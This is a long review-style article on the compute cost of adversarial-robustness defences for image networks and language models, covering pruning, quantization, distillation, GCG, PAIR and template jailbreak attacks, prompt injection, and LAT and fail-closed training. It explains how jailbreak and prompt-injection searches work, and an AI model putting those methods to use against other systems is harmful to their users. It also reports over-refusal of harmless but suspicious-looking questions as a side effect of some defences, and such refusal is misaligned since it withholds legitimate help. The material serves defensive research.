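Removing 95% of a network's weights shrinks it by less than a factor of 20, because the positions of the remaining weights must also be stored. ResNet-18 has about 11.2 million weights, which take up 11.2 MB at one byte each. The 560,000 that remain take up 0.56 MB, but marking every position as kept or removed with a single bit adds 1.4 MB. The total is about 2 MB, a reduction by a factor of less than six. Storing the gaps between the remaining weights instead brings the total down to about 1.1 MB.

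Scattered zeros also do little to speed up a network on ordinary chips, which multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. Removing entire filters leaves smaller blocks that any chip can multiply faster, but it gives less freedom over which weights to keep.

Low-rank compression, which replaces a large weight matrix with the product of smaller ones, also leaves regular blocks. A 1,000×1,000 matrix has a million weights, while a 1,000×20 matrix, a 20×20 core and a 20×1,000 matrix have 40,400 in total, a reduction of 96%. The core may stretch some directions far more than others, and an attacker could exploit the most stretched ones. *Dynamical Low-Rank Compression of Neural Networks with Robustness under Adversarial Attacks* (Schotthöfer, Yang and Schnake, 2025) adds a penalty during training that limits this imbalance, and reports compression of over 94% with adversarial accuracy equal to or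 better than that of uncompressed baselines. This result is less impressive if the baselines had only ordinary training, because their adversarial accuracy would be easy to match.

### Storing each weight in fewer bits

Quantization stores each 32-bit weight as a small whole number, with one scale factor shared by many weights. With 8 bits, storage falls by a factor of four, and weights between −0.5 and 0.5 become whole numbers from −127 to 127. Each whole-number step represents a change of about 0.004 in the weight, so rounding moves a weight by at most 0.002. Many microcontrollers have no floating-point hardware, as *From Tiny Machine Learning to Tiny Deep Learning* points out, so whole numbers are nearly essential on them.

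The same rounding applies to the values between layers, where it can weaken or strengthen an attack. Suppose the step is 1 and a value is 0.4, which rounds to 0. An attack that adds 0.05 has no effect, because 0.45 also rounds to 0. An attack that adds 0.15 makes the value 0.55, which rounds to 1, so a change of 0.15 becomes a change of 1. Costa and Pinto found in practice that quantization damps small perturbations and sometimes amplifies large ones.

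In tests of ten attacks on three image networks (one for CIFAR-10, one that detects people and one that detects disease in coffee plants), undefended 8-bit versions were generally more robust than 16-bit ones, which were more robust than the 32-bit originals. Images were, on average, further from the decision boundary at lower precision. But the gradients that some attacks estimated also exploded or vanished, a familiar sign that apparent robustness comes from a failing attack.

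Costa and Pinto knew of this risk and included attacks that don't rely on gradients. But they ran their white-box attacks on the 32-bit network and transferred the results to the quantized one, because its number format doesn't allow exact gradients. *Breaking TinyML* (2026) objects that earlier findings of this kind come from applying existing attacks without adapting them to the hardware.

*AERIAL* (2026) suggests that the extra robustness from quantization can disappear when gradients are available to the attacker. It studies networks that decode recordings of brain activity, and simulates 8-bit versions so that an attack can compute gradients through them. At an attack budget of 0.005, one of these networks, EEGNet, scored 22.83% at full precision and 22.57% after quantization. Attacks made on either version worked almost as well on the other. In a version trained to account for quantization,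 the gradients pointed in nearly the same direction as at full precision (cosine similarity 0.998).

The simulation also came close to results on a real device. On a Jetson Orin Nano, a small computer board with its own GPU, EEGNet's 8-bit accuracy under PGD was 27.78%, compared with 27.58% in simulation. That is an average over nine people's recordings from a single training run. A Jetson is far more powerful than a microcontroller, and EEGNet classifies brain signals rather than photographs, so neither study settles the question for every device. It seems safest to expect 8-bit weights to save storage and change robustness little.

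Quantization works well enough for adversarially trained networks. Costa and Pinto found that training-based defences moved images further from the decision boundary and that this gain survived quantization. Defences that clean up the image first did better against small perturbations but fell short against larger ones, and they require computation on the device. They would also face a harder test from an attacker who builds the clean-up step into the attack, as Athalye and colleagues did to break several earlier defences.

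### Learning from a larger network

In knowledge distillation, a small network (the student) learns to reproduce the outputs of a large one (the teacher). The teacher's output for a picture of a horse might be 70% horse, 20% deer and 10% dog, which gives the student more information than the label "horse" alone. Researchers initially hoped that distillation alone would stop attacks, but Carlini and Wagner designed stronger attacks that defeated it. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (2026) reports that later research found that adversarial training creates the robustness and distillation transfers it.

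ARD, which Goldblum and colleagues introduced in 2020, trains the student on attacked images to match the output that a robust teacher gives on the clean images. Its loss also uses the correct label. RSLAD, from 2021, drops the label and uses the teacher's probabilities throughout, including when it searches for the attack.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Collaboratively Guided Adversarial Robust Distillation with Teacher-Favorable Examples*, add a second altered image. Their method, CGARD, looks within the perturbation budget for an image $x_S$ that is bad for the student, and for an image $x_T$ on which the teacher is at least as confident in the right class as on the clean image. It searches for both at once, over ten steps, by pushing the student's output on $x_S$ and the teacher's output on $x_T$ as far apart as it can. The student then minimises

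$$0.3\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x_T)\,\|\,p_S(x_S)\big) + 0.7\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p_T(x_S)\,\|\,p_S(x_S)\big),$$

where $p_T$ and $p_S$ are the class probabilities of teacher and student. The first term pulls the student towards the teacher's answer in favourable conditions, and the second towards its answer on the attacked image itself.

Li and colleagues retrained the older methods under the same conditions, with a WideResNet-34-10 of about 46 million parameters as the teacher. The teacher correctly classifies 84.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images and 54.3% under AutoAttack. The table lists the students' accuracy on clean images, then under AutoAttack.

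| Training | ResNet-18 (about 11 million parameters) | MobileNetV2 (about 2.3 million) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.3% / 0.0% | 91.8% / 0.0% |
| PGD, no teacher | 82.5% / 48.0% | 80.0% / 45.1% |
| ARD | 83.3% / 50.0% | 81.8% / 48.7% |
| RSLAD | 83.0% / 51.5% | 83.1% / 50.3% |
| CGARD | 83.0% / 52.5% | 82.2% / 50.9% |

MobileNetV2, which was designed for phones, has a twentieth of the teacher's parameters. Its robust accuracy is 3.5 points lower than the teacher's, and would be 9 points lower if it were trained without a teacher. RSLAD already provided most of that benefit in 2021. CGARD beats the best older method by about half a point, reported without error bars.

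Searching for both images at once seems to matter. When Li and colleagues fixed the teacher's image first and then searched for the student's, ResNet-18 scored 51.0%. Using either term of the loss alone gave 51.8%.

Training takes more compute when the search for adversarial inputs uses the teacher, because each search step also needs a forward and a backward pass through it. A forward pass of the teacher takes about 12 times as much arithmetic as one of ResNet-18, so training the student this way takes more than ten times as much as ordinary ten-step PGD training of the same student. Even so, 300 epochs take only about $4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, or roughly $10 to $100 at the rental prices assumed earlier, and the finished student is no larger or slower.

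A more robust teacher doesn't always produce a more robust student. *Sample-wise Adaptive Weighting for Transfer Consistency in Adversarial Distillation* (2025) uses teachers chosen because they are robust but pass on their robustness poorly. With one of them, a ResNet-18 student scored 41.7% under AutoAttack when trained with ARD and 44.4% with RSLAD, both below the 48.0% that Li and colleagues got from PGD training without a teacher. The paper's own method raised the score to 50.1%. A developer who takes a teacher from the top of a leaderboard should also train a student without one, to check that the teacher helps.

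### Choosing between accuracy and robustness on the device

An adversarially trained network gives up some clean accuracy all the time, even when nobody is attacking. Kundu, Sundaresan and colleagues, in *FLOAT*, built a single network that lets the user change this balance at run time. It adds random noise to the weights of each layer:

$$\hat\theta = \theta + \lambda\,\alpha\,\eta$$

Here $\theta$ is the layer's weights and $\eta$ is noise with the same spread as those weights. Each layer has its own noise strength $\alpha$, learned during training. Half of every training batch is clean images, processed with $\lambda = 0$, and the other half is images altered by seven-step PGD, processed with $\lambda = 1$. The network keeps separate batch-normalisation values for clean and attacked images because the two produce different statistics inside it.

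After training, a FLOAT user can set the noise anywhere from off to fully on. With the noise off, a ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10 scored 94.8% on clean images and 22.5% under PGD attack. With it fully on, the scores were 89.1% and 56.7%. At 8 bits per weight, the network takes up about 21 MB, whereas OAT, an earlier network with the same kind of setting, takes up 31 MB because it needs extra layers. Adding the noise increases the arithmetic by about 1%. Kundu and colleagues estimate that FLOAT's layers run up to 1.66 times as fast as OAT's, but they calculated this from a formula for memory and multiplication delays and didn't time it on a chip.

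They also pruned the network during training, which leaves the dial working. All the figures below are for ResNet-34 on CIFAR-10.

| Version | Reduction in parameters | Noise off (clean / PGD) | Noise on (clean / PGD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | none | 94.8% / 22.5% | 89.1% / 56.7% |
| Scattered weights removed | 10 times | 94.1% / 18.7% | 88.6% / 55.9% |
| Whole channels removed | 2.9 times | 93.8% / 17.2% | 86.9% / 53.2% |
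| Half width, scattered weights removed | 4.8 times | 94.3% / 19.1% | 88.9% / 55.4% |

The robust accuracy figures in the table are for PGD attacks, so they aren't comparable with the AutoAttack figures elsewhere. They are also probably too high, because random noise makes attacks harder to run properly. Kundu and colleagues did use the version of AutoAttack meant for random networks, but the table doesn't include those results.

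The dial also works only if somebody knows when to turn it. Adversarial images look normal, so an attacker can wait until the noise is off. The dial would make sense where the risk depends on something the device can observe, such as whether a picture comes from its own camera or from a stranger. Kundu and colleagues leave automatic selection of the setting to future work.

### Pruning for a particular chip

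A network's speed depends on how its computation fits the hardware, so having fewer parameters doesn't guarantee that it runs faster. *ARMOR* (Wickramasinghe, Ye and colleagues, 2026) prunes networks to suit the chip they will run on, an FPGA, whose circuits a designer can reconfigure for each network. The networks recognise vehicles and ships in radar images, which small satellites may have to do on board.

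After adversarial training, a program estimates how much time, arithmetic or chip area removing each channel would save. It divides this saving by the channel's importance to robustness, removes the channel with the highest ratio, and repeats. The user sets how much accuracy under PGD the network may lose. The program produces several candidate networks at different stages of pruning. It stores most of the chosen network's weights in 8 bits and generates a circuit sized to fit that network.

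In the best cases, the compressed networks were 18.3 times smaller and needed 3.1 times fewer multiplications while keeping their robustness within the tolerance. The FPGA classified an image up to 6.4 times faster than a GPU and used up to 33 times less energy. Compared with an ordinary processor, it was up to 68 times faster and used up to 170 times less energy. Part of that gain comes from the purpose-built circuit and would also occur with a non-robust network, but the results show that an adversarially trained network can benefit from the same engineering as any other. The main weakness is that Wickramasinghe and colleagues define robustness as accuracy under PGD alone.

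### How much robustness fits

The results below are AutoAttack accuracies on CIFAR-10 at a budget of 8/255. Storage is calculated at one byte per parameter, and the pruned networks need some more to record the positions of their weights. Nobody has measured all of these networks at 8 bits, so the accuracies are for the versions that the researchers tested.

| Network | Parameters | Storage | Under AutoAttack |
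|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16 | 366 million | 366 MB | 73.7% |
| WideResNet-82-8 | 79 million | 79 MB | 71.6% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 36 MB | 67.3% |
| ResNet-18, CGARD | 11 million | 11 MB | 52.5% |
| MobileNetV2, CGARD | 2.3 million | 2.3 MB | 50.9% |
| ResNet-18, 95% pruned with S2AP | 0.56 million | 0.56 MB | 49.5% |
| ResNet-18, 99% pruned with S2AP | 0.11 million | 0.11 MB | 43.0% |

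The 15-point drop in the middle of the table is due more to training data than to size. The three WideResNets trained on millions of generated images, while the smaller networks had only the 50,000 originals. For a WideResNet with 6 million parameters and 100 million good images, the formula of Bartoldson and colleagues predicts about 64% under their 40-step attack. Even if that is a few points too high, it suggests that the small networks in the table could be considerably more robust with more data. The training would take relatively little compute, about $5 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, and adding distillation might help further.

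A phone can therefore run a 79-million-parameter CIFAR-10 network that is only 2 points less robust than the best one. The main obstacle to using robust networks on phones is their error rate, since even the best one misclassifies a quarter of attacked images. That may be acceptable for sorting a photo album, where an attack would do little harm, but not for a check that has to withstand a determined attacker.

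The loss in accuracy is much larger on a microcontroller. According to *Tiny Machine Learning*, a network called MCUNet reaches 71.8% on clean ImageNet pictures within 2 MB of flash and 512 kB of SRAM. The ResNet-50 that Piras and colleagues pruned to 1.3 million weights would take up a similar amount of flash, but it scores 43.9% on clean pictures and 22.1% under attack. MCUNet's designers built it for small chips, while the pruned network started out large, so a robust network designed for the chip might do better. For now, a robust classifier running on a microcontroller would misclassify more than half of clean pictures when sorting them into 1,000 categories.

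Simple tasks are the exception because small networks can be robust on them. The MNIST networks of Mądry and colleagues reached roughly 90% accuracy under attack with around 200,000 parameters, which take up 0.2 MB at one byte each. A chip that reads clear, high-contrast digits, such as those on a utility meter, could plausibly run a robust network today.

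## Do these defences and their costs carry over to language models?

A language model reads tokens and writes an answer, and its attackers usually want something worse than a wrong label. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets the model to give an answer its developer trained it to refuse. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or document, and a model working for someone else reads and follows them. For both attacks, the attack success rate is the share of attempts that produce the forbidden answer or action.

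Text has no agreed counterpart to the budget of 8/255, because a user can type anything. Researchers instead limit the form of the attack, for example to ten tokens added at the end of a prompt. Robustness under that limit doesn't guarantee robustness to a reworded request. Researchers also have to determine whether an answer is harmful, and they usually use another language model to do this, which makes mistakes.

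### Searching through text

PGD can change a pixel's value from 100 to 102, but tokens are discrete, with no intermediate values between them. An attacker who adds ten tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 has about $10^{47}$ possible combinations, far too many to try them all.

The standard attack for someone who has the model's weights is greedy coordinate gradient (GCG). It searches for a prompt with a low loss, which measures how far the model is from producing the output the attacker wants, such as the wrong label or an answer that begins by agreeing to the request. Each token enters the model as an embedding, a list of numbers, so the loss has a gradient with respect to the embedding. GCG uses this gradient to shortlist replacement tokens, runs the model on a sample of the resulting prompts, and keeps the prompt with the lowest loss. It has to test the candidates because the gradient is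 only accurate for tiny changes, and swapping a token is a large one.

This makes the search slow. In *Risk Under Pressure*, Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) count one round of GCG with 128 candidates as about 131 forward passes, excluding those needed to generate the model's answer. Each round changes only one token, whereas a PGD step changes every pixel and takes about two forward passes. Running 128 rounds of GCG on one prompt therefore takes nearly 17,000 forward passes, compared with about 20 for a ten-step PGD attack on an image.

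Other attacks don't need gradients. BEAST builds the added text token by token and keeps the few versions with the lowest loss. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request until a judge rates the attack successful. Template attacks put the request inside ready-made text without optimising anything, so each attempt takes very little compute.

### Training on text, embeddings or internal states

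The min-max objective works for language models too, and the training methods differ mainly in what the attack is allowed to change.

R2D2 trains on text found by a search such as GCG. A full search for every update would take too long, so R2D2 keeps a pool of attacked prompts and refreshes them as the model changes. Adversarial training on images, by contrast, discards each adversarial example after one use.

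Continuous adversarial training (CAT) perturbs the embeddings instead of the tokens. Latent adversarial training (LAT) perturbs the hidden states, the lists of numbers that one layer passes to the next. Embeddings and hidden states can both change gradually, so PGD works on them. Each step then takes a forward and a backward pass instead of more than a hundred forward passes. LAT can save a little more computation because the attack doesn't affect the layers below the perturbed one, so they need to run only once.

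The perturbed embeddings and hidden states usually don't correspond to any real text, so only experiments can show whether training on them protects against attacks that people can type. He, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates*, using three language models that they had turned into classifiers of film reviews. The table gives the compute per training step in trillions of FLOPs, then GCG's success rate. LAT-ReFT is their method.

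| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Pythia-1.4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – / 97% | – / 99% | – / 97% |
| R2D2 | 3,750 / 58% | 331 / 35% | 162 / 19% |
| CAT | 185 / 8% | 76 / 35% | 32 / 19% |
| LAT | 167 / 2% | 66 / 10% | 29 / 14% |
| LAT-ReFT | 140 / 15% | 39 / 26% | 20 / 33% |

LAT was more robust than R2D2 and took less compute on all three models, though the size of the difference in compute is less certain. R2D2 took about five times as much compute per step as LAT on the two smaller models but 22 times as much on Llama. Llama has less than three times as many parameters as the Qwen model, so differences in settings probably explain much of that jump. He and colleagues also note that R2D2 might improve with more rounds of training.

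### LAT-ReFT: a cheaper version of LAT

Even in LAT, eight PGD steps account for about two-thirds of the computation. LAT-ReFT reduces the cost of both the weight update and the attack. For the update, it freezes the whole model and trains only a small correction to the hidden states at one layer:

$$\Phi(h) = h + R^\top (W h + b - R h)$$

Here $h$ is a token's hidden state, and $R$ specifies a few directions in it. The correction replaces the part of $h$ along those directions with $Wh + b$ and leaves the rest unchanged. Together, $R$, $W$ and $b$ have at most 0.02% as many parameters as the model.

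LAT-ReFT computes its perturbation by running PGD on a copy of the model with a quarter of the MLP neurons removed, then applies it to the full model. MLP blocks contain about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters. The choice of which neurons to remove matters. On the Pythia model, GCG attacks succeeded 33% of the time when the removed neurons were those that contributed least to the loss, compared with 95% when they were chosen at random.

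Compared with LAT, the method used 16% fewer FLOPs per step on Llama, 41% fewer on Qwen and 31% fewer on Pythia, an average of 29.6%. Peak memory fell by 57% to 74%. But GCG succeeded much more often, and on Qwen the success rate of randomly chosen tokens rose from 6% to 38%. There also seems to be little room to save more by shrinking the copy further, since removing half its neurons raised GCG's success rate on Pythia to 89%.

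For a developer who can already run LAT, LAT-ReFT's 30% compute saving does not justify several times as many successful attacks. The memory saving is a better reason to use LAT-ReFT, because it could allow adversarial training on a GPU too small for LAT.

### Does a larger model resist attacks better?

For images, larger networks were little better against PGD without adversarial training. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025; first released in 2024) tested whether the same is true of text. The study used the Pythia models, from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 14 billion.

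Most of the tests were two-way classification tasks:

- whether an email is spam;
- whether a film review is positive;
- which of two assistant conversations is more helpful;
- which of two assistant conversations is less harmful;
- whether two passwords match;
- which of two words is longer.

These tasks have definite answers, and even the smallest models do them well, except for the two that compare conversations. Howe and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the model had answered correctly before the attack, so that mistakes it would have made anyway didn't count as a lack of robustness.

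Without adversarial training, larger models were more robust on some tasks but not on others. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million. Size made no visible difference on the word-length task. Larger Qwen models were somewhat more robust on film reviews and harmlessness but not on spam.

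The study also included one generative test, in which chat versions of Qwen2.5 received harmful requests, and the larger models were consistently more robust. Howe and colleagues think this is because the chat models had already been through safety training, which larger models learn from more efficiently. That explanation fits their other results, but they didn't compare the chat models with versions that lacked safety training.

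### What adversarial training adds

Howe and colleagues adversarially trained the ordinary classifiers in rounds. In each round, they attacked 200 training examples using the current model, added the results to a pool, and trained the model on 1,000 examples drawn from the pool and from clean data. On several tasks, five rounds reduced the attack success rate from over 90% to under 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Accuracy on clean text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike in image classification.

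Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and therefore fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute in total, because each round takes more in a larger model. Adversarial training didn't widen any initial lead in robustness that the larger models had.

Some of the protection carried over to other attacks. Training against GCG protected models of all sizes against BEAST, a weaker attack. When the attacker inserted tokens 90% of the way through the text instead of at the end, large models kept most of their robustness and small ones kept less. When the tokens came at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Moving the tokens to the beginning is a very small change of threat model, so this failure makes it less likely that training against one kind of attack will protect a model against all of them.

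### Attack compute against defence compute

Attackers and defenders can both use more compute. Howe and colleagues found that on the spam task, at every model size, doubling the compute used for adversarial training less than doubled the compute an attacker would need to succeed 2% of the time. If attack compute grew as the square root of defence compute, for example, doubling the defender's compute would raise the attacker's by only 41%, and the defender would need four times as much compute to double the attacker's.

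As the models grew, the compute needed to attack them rose relative to the compute needed to defend them. Howe and colleagues suggest that sufficiently large adversarially trained models might eventually take more compute to attack than to defend, but this depends on the trend continuing well beyond the models they tested.

We can't infer from these growth rates whether the developer or the attacker uses more compute today. The developer does the training once, whereas the attacker needs compute for each prompt. On the spam task, an attack that used a millionth of a Pythia model's pretraining compute succeeded about half the time before adversarial training. After adversarial training that used 0.001% of pretraining compute, the same attack succeeded less than 10% of the time, though an attacker may need only one success. The training therefore used only as much compute as ten such attacks.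 This ratio is rough because Howe and colleagues found a bug and had to correct some of their Pythia compute figures by hand.

### A reanalysis of the training cost

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) uses the public data from these experiments to study how the compute needed for the defence grows with model size. It is a single-author preprint, and Canale registered the analysis plan before looking at the outcomes. For eight Pythia classifiers with 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, he measured how much compute each needed before GCG's success rate on spam fell to 10% or less and stayed there at the next check. This includes the compute used to search for attacks.

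With $N$ for the number of parameters, the result was

$$\text{defence compute} \propto N^{0.60},$$

with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times as large therefore needs about four times as much defence compute, or between 2.6 and 6 times as much over the interval. All the Pythia models trained on the same 300 billion tokens, so their pretraining compute grows in proportion to $N$. As a share of pretraining, the defence fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest.

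Pretraining the largest model took about $4.7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOPs, by the usual rule of six FLOPs per parameter per token. Defending it then took about $1.4 \times 10^{18}$ FLOPs, as much as the traditional 100-epoch run on CIFAR-10. The defence costs between $3 and $30 at the rental prices assumed earlier.

The exponent was also below 1 on the other three tasks that Canale analysed, at 0.35 for film reviews, 0.40 for passwords and 0.49 for word length. The main weakness is that the training recipe changed with model size. The smallest model trained for 60 rounds and the largest for 5, and the attacks grew stronger more slowly for the small models. This probably overstated the resources needed to defend the small models, which would make the exponent too low. The four smallest models shared a recipe, but their results are too uncertain to help, with an interval of −0.37 to 0.87 for the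 exponent.

The exponent also applies to only one method. Training against randomly chosen tokens never reduced GCG's success rate to 10%, however much compute was used. Canale makes no claim about current frontier models, and the data come from small classifiers facing one kind of attack.

Even so, the result points to an important difference from image classification. As with the speech recognisers of Nafez and colleagues, the defence is applied in a short final stage of training, so running the attack multiplies the cost of only a small part of training. Developers also make language models large to improve their general ability, so robustness isn't the main reason for the cost of running a large one.

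### Refusing too much

A chat model can resist jailbreaks by refusing anything that looks suspicious, including harmless questions. In *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, Coalson and Hong (2026) measured this side effect in five chat models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. They also propose a defence that needs no search for attacks during training.

Their method builds on the earlier finding that refusal depends heavily on a single direction in the hidden states. One can estimate this direction by subtracting the average hidden state for harmless prompts from the average for harmful ones. Removing it from the hidden states makes a model answer requests it would otherwise refuse. Coalson and Hong found that six kinds of jailbreak all weaken the model's activity along this direction, by up to 83%. They therefore train the model to have several independent ways of refusing:

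1. Find a direction that the model's refusals depend on.
2. Remove that direction, and all those found in earlier rounds, from every hidden state while the model reads harmful prompts.
3. Train the model to refuse those prompts anyway, while keeping its answers to harmless prompts close to the original model's.
4. Repeat, for ten rounds in all.

They call the result fail-closed, after safety systems that lock when a part fails. The table shows results averaged over the five models. DeepRefusal, an earlier method, removes only one direction. The last column is a score out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation quality.

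| Training | Forward and backward passes per update | Jailbreak success | Answers harmless prompts that look harmful | Answers ordinary prompts | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added defence | – | 28.4% | 92.4% | 98.4% | 6.6 |
| CAT | 11 each | 4.5% | 46.4% | 94.7% | 5.6 |
| LAT | 11 each | 2.1% | 61.2% | 94.0% | 5.9 |
| DeepRefusal | 1 each | 3.3% | 59.6% | 94.2% | 5.8 |
| Fail-closed | about 2 each | 1.6% | 79.6% | 97.5% | 6.3 |

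CAT and LAT stop most of the jailbreaks, but the models then refuse many harmless questions that sound dangerous. The effect varies a lot between models. With CAT, Llama-3-8B answered 18% of these questions, down from 98%. With LAT, Qwen2.5-14B answered 86%, down from 94%. On ordinary prompts the loss is only about 4 points, so most users might rarely notice it, but someone who asks about medicines or computer security could get refusals often.

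Fail-closed training needs about 5.5 times fewer passes per update than CAT and LAT, but total training compute also depends on how many updates each method needs. Fail-closed training has ten rounds, and each round goes through about 10,000 examples and requires a search for a new direction.

Its advantage in robustness over LAT is 0.44 percentage points, which could be due to chance ($p = 0.051$). Its advantage on harmless questions is much larger, but the test may overstate this advantage. Coalson and Hong included 200 prompts from XSTest, the collection of harmless but suspicious-looking questions, in their training data, then tested on 50 others from the same collection.

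These success rates depend on what the attacker can do. When an attacker could try up to 7,200 random variations of each prompt, the success rate against fail-closed training rose to 14% on one model and 12% on another. The figures for LAT were 20% and 10%. When the attacker instead controlled the beginning of the model's answer, more than 80% of attacks on the fail-closed Llama-3-8B succeeded.

Attacks designed for a particular defence may also succeed far more often than general attacks, as they did for images. Ehghaghi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Nasr and colleagues in which such attacks broke 12 recent defences, with success rates above 90%. For most of those defences, the attack success rates originally reported were near zero.

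### How much more does a larger model cost to attack?

Ehghaghi and colleagues argue that success rates alone don't measure how much work an attacker has to do. They gave each attack up to ten tries per prompt and added up the FLOPs, including those of a judge model that checks the answers. For three sizes of Qwen2.5 chat model, the table gives the average compute, in trillions of FLOPs, at which the attack had succeeded on half the prompts, followed by the success rate after ten tries.

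| Attack | 0.5 billion parameters | 3 billion | 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20 / 99% | 174 / 81% | 400 / 73% |
| PAIR | 16 / 99% | 34 / 97% | 39 / 97% |
| Templates | 8 / 99% | 13 / 98% | 23 / 94% |

Attacking the largest model with GCG took 20 times as much compute as attacking the smallest. But the largest model is about 15 times as big, so each pass through it takes about 15 times as much compute, and the attack needed only about a third more passes. Howe and colleagues likewise found that GCG needed similar numbers of rounds against Qwen2.5 models of different sizes. Most of the extra compute comes from running a bigger model, and honest users' queries need more compute for the same reason.

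The final success rates differ much less than the compute. GCG's success rate fell by 26 points from the smallest model to the largest, while the template attack's fell by 5 and PAIR's by 2. An attacker facing the largest model can choose one of the attacks that need less compute. The gap for GCG might shrink with more rounds, since ten is a short search and Howe and colleagues found that success rises smoothly with attack compute.

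The absolute compute figures deserve some caution, because by the paper's formula and text lengths, one call to the judge would take about 30 trillion FLOPs, more than the totals reported for the template attack. The running times are easier to interpret. A GCG run over 200 prompts took 3 to 10 hours on one GPU, or at most three minutes per prompt, which costs about 15 cents at $3 an hour. A 20-fold increase in compute doesn't deter many people when the final price is this low.

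Attackers can also search on a small model and use the result on a larger one. Text that Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised on the 0.5-billion-parameter model succeeded against Qwen3-8B on 15% of prompts. The success rate soon levelled off with more searching.

Safety training can also make a model more vulnerable to attacks it didn't cover. Qwen3-4B-SafeRL is a version of Qwen3-4B with extra reinforcement learning on adversarial prompts in natural language. PAIR's success rate fell from 98% on the original to 75% on this version, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. Later training can weaken earlier protection. In the Tulu 3 family, template attacks succeeded on 50% of prompts after the first stage of fine-tuning and on 90% after the last. A developer who continues training a defended model therefore needs to test it again.

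### What developers report

Google and OpenAI both use adversarial training in products they sell. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) describes how Google applied it to Gemini 2.5. Google's researchers created conversations in which the model uses tools, ran an automated attack to find effective injections, and inserted these into the conversations. They then fine-tuned the model on examples of the behaviour they wanted, and also used reinforcement learning. They kept the example answers as close as possible to what the model would have written anyway, to reduce the risk of making its ordinary answers worse. Google treats this training as one layer of protection, alongside defences outside the model.

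In October 2025, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a browser in which a model can act for the user. According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI's chief information security officer, Dane Stuckey, said the company had rewarded the model in training for ignoring malicious instructions. He also called prompt injection "a frontier, unsolved security problem".

OpenAI later gave the Atlas agent a newly adversarially trained model and stronger safeguards around it because the company's automated testing had found a new class of prompt-injection attacks. TechInformed reports that OpenAI compared the threat to online scams that keep evolving, and that OpenAI said the defences would need continuous strengthening.

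OpenAI also trains models as attackers, and its *GPT‑Red* describes one built to find weaknesses in other models. OpenAI's earlier models were highly vulnerable to this attacker's prompt injections, so the company used it to adversarially train GPT‑5.6, which it says is much more robust as a result. OpenAI also says that its latest models have saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so a high score on those tests is now weak evidence of robustness. GPT‑5.6's resistance to GPT‑Red is evidence of progress against the attacks it trained on, but different attacks could still work, as adversarial tokens placed at the start of the text did in Howe and colleagues' experiments.

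These products show that companies already training frontier models can afford adversarial training. The expense can recur, though, because each new class of attack can require another round of training, more testing for needless refusals, and another product update. Training an attacker such as GPT‑Red takes additional compute, which the per-step figures for R2D2, CAT and LAT don't include.

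## When do they pay in an everyday product, and what is used instead?

Google and OpenAI train models adversarially, but most organisations that use machine learning seem to do little about adversarial examples. Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020). Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 did nothing to secure their machine-learning systems. Ten said the attack that would hurt them most was poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training data, and only two named adversarial examples. Most of the organisations worked in security-sensitive fields such as finance, health care and cybersecurity, so the average firm at the time probably did even less.

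Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022) surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*. About 17% had seen someone get around an AI system, but only three described an attack with altered inputs (evasion). Two of the three cases were image-recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the respondents doubted that anyone had caused them on purpose.

Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant to their work also explained why. Eleven said attackers couldn't reach the inputs, ten said evasion didn't apply to their product, and seven doubted anyone would bother. The cost of defending wasn't among the five most common reasons, but the question was about whether the attack mattered, so respondents had little reason to mention cost.

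For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about obstacles to defending their models. Only one had tested a model for adversarial weaknesses before release, and none monitored for attacks afterwards. Several said they had no time. One put the expense at "three or four very expensive individuals" and millions of dollars a year, so he was thinking more of expert staff than of GPUs. Another said a bank would not give up any accuracy, because errors cost it money. Many would have used a ready-made defence from a popular software library, but none knew of one.

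Some of the confidence that participants expressed in these studies is misplaced. One of Mink and colleagues' interviewees worked for a company that let customers query its models over the internet. He thought an attacker would first have to break into the company's own systems, but a black-box attack requires only the ability to query the model. Some of the 11 people who told Grosse and colleagues that attackers couldn't reach their inputs may have made the same mistake.

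More recent evidence is limited. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026) surveyed only 12 professionals. Eight had worked with neural networks, and four of those saw potential security problems in convolutional networks, the family that includes WideResNets.

### Do real attackers behave like the benchmark?

Some evidence supports practitioners who doubt the benchmark. *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that research often assumes attackers have more access, including more queries, than they would in practice. It also found that every attack it studied was possible against some real systems. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) notes that most research on attacks concerns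 evasion, while practitioners worry more about poisoning and stolen models.

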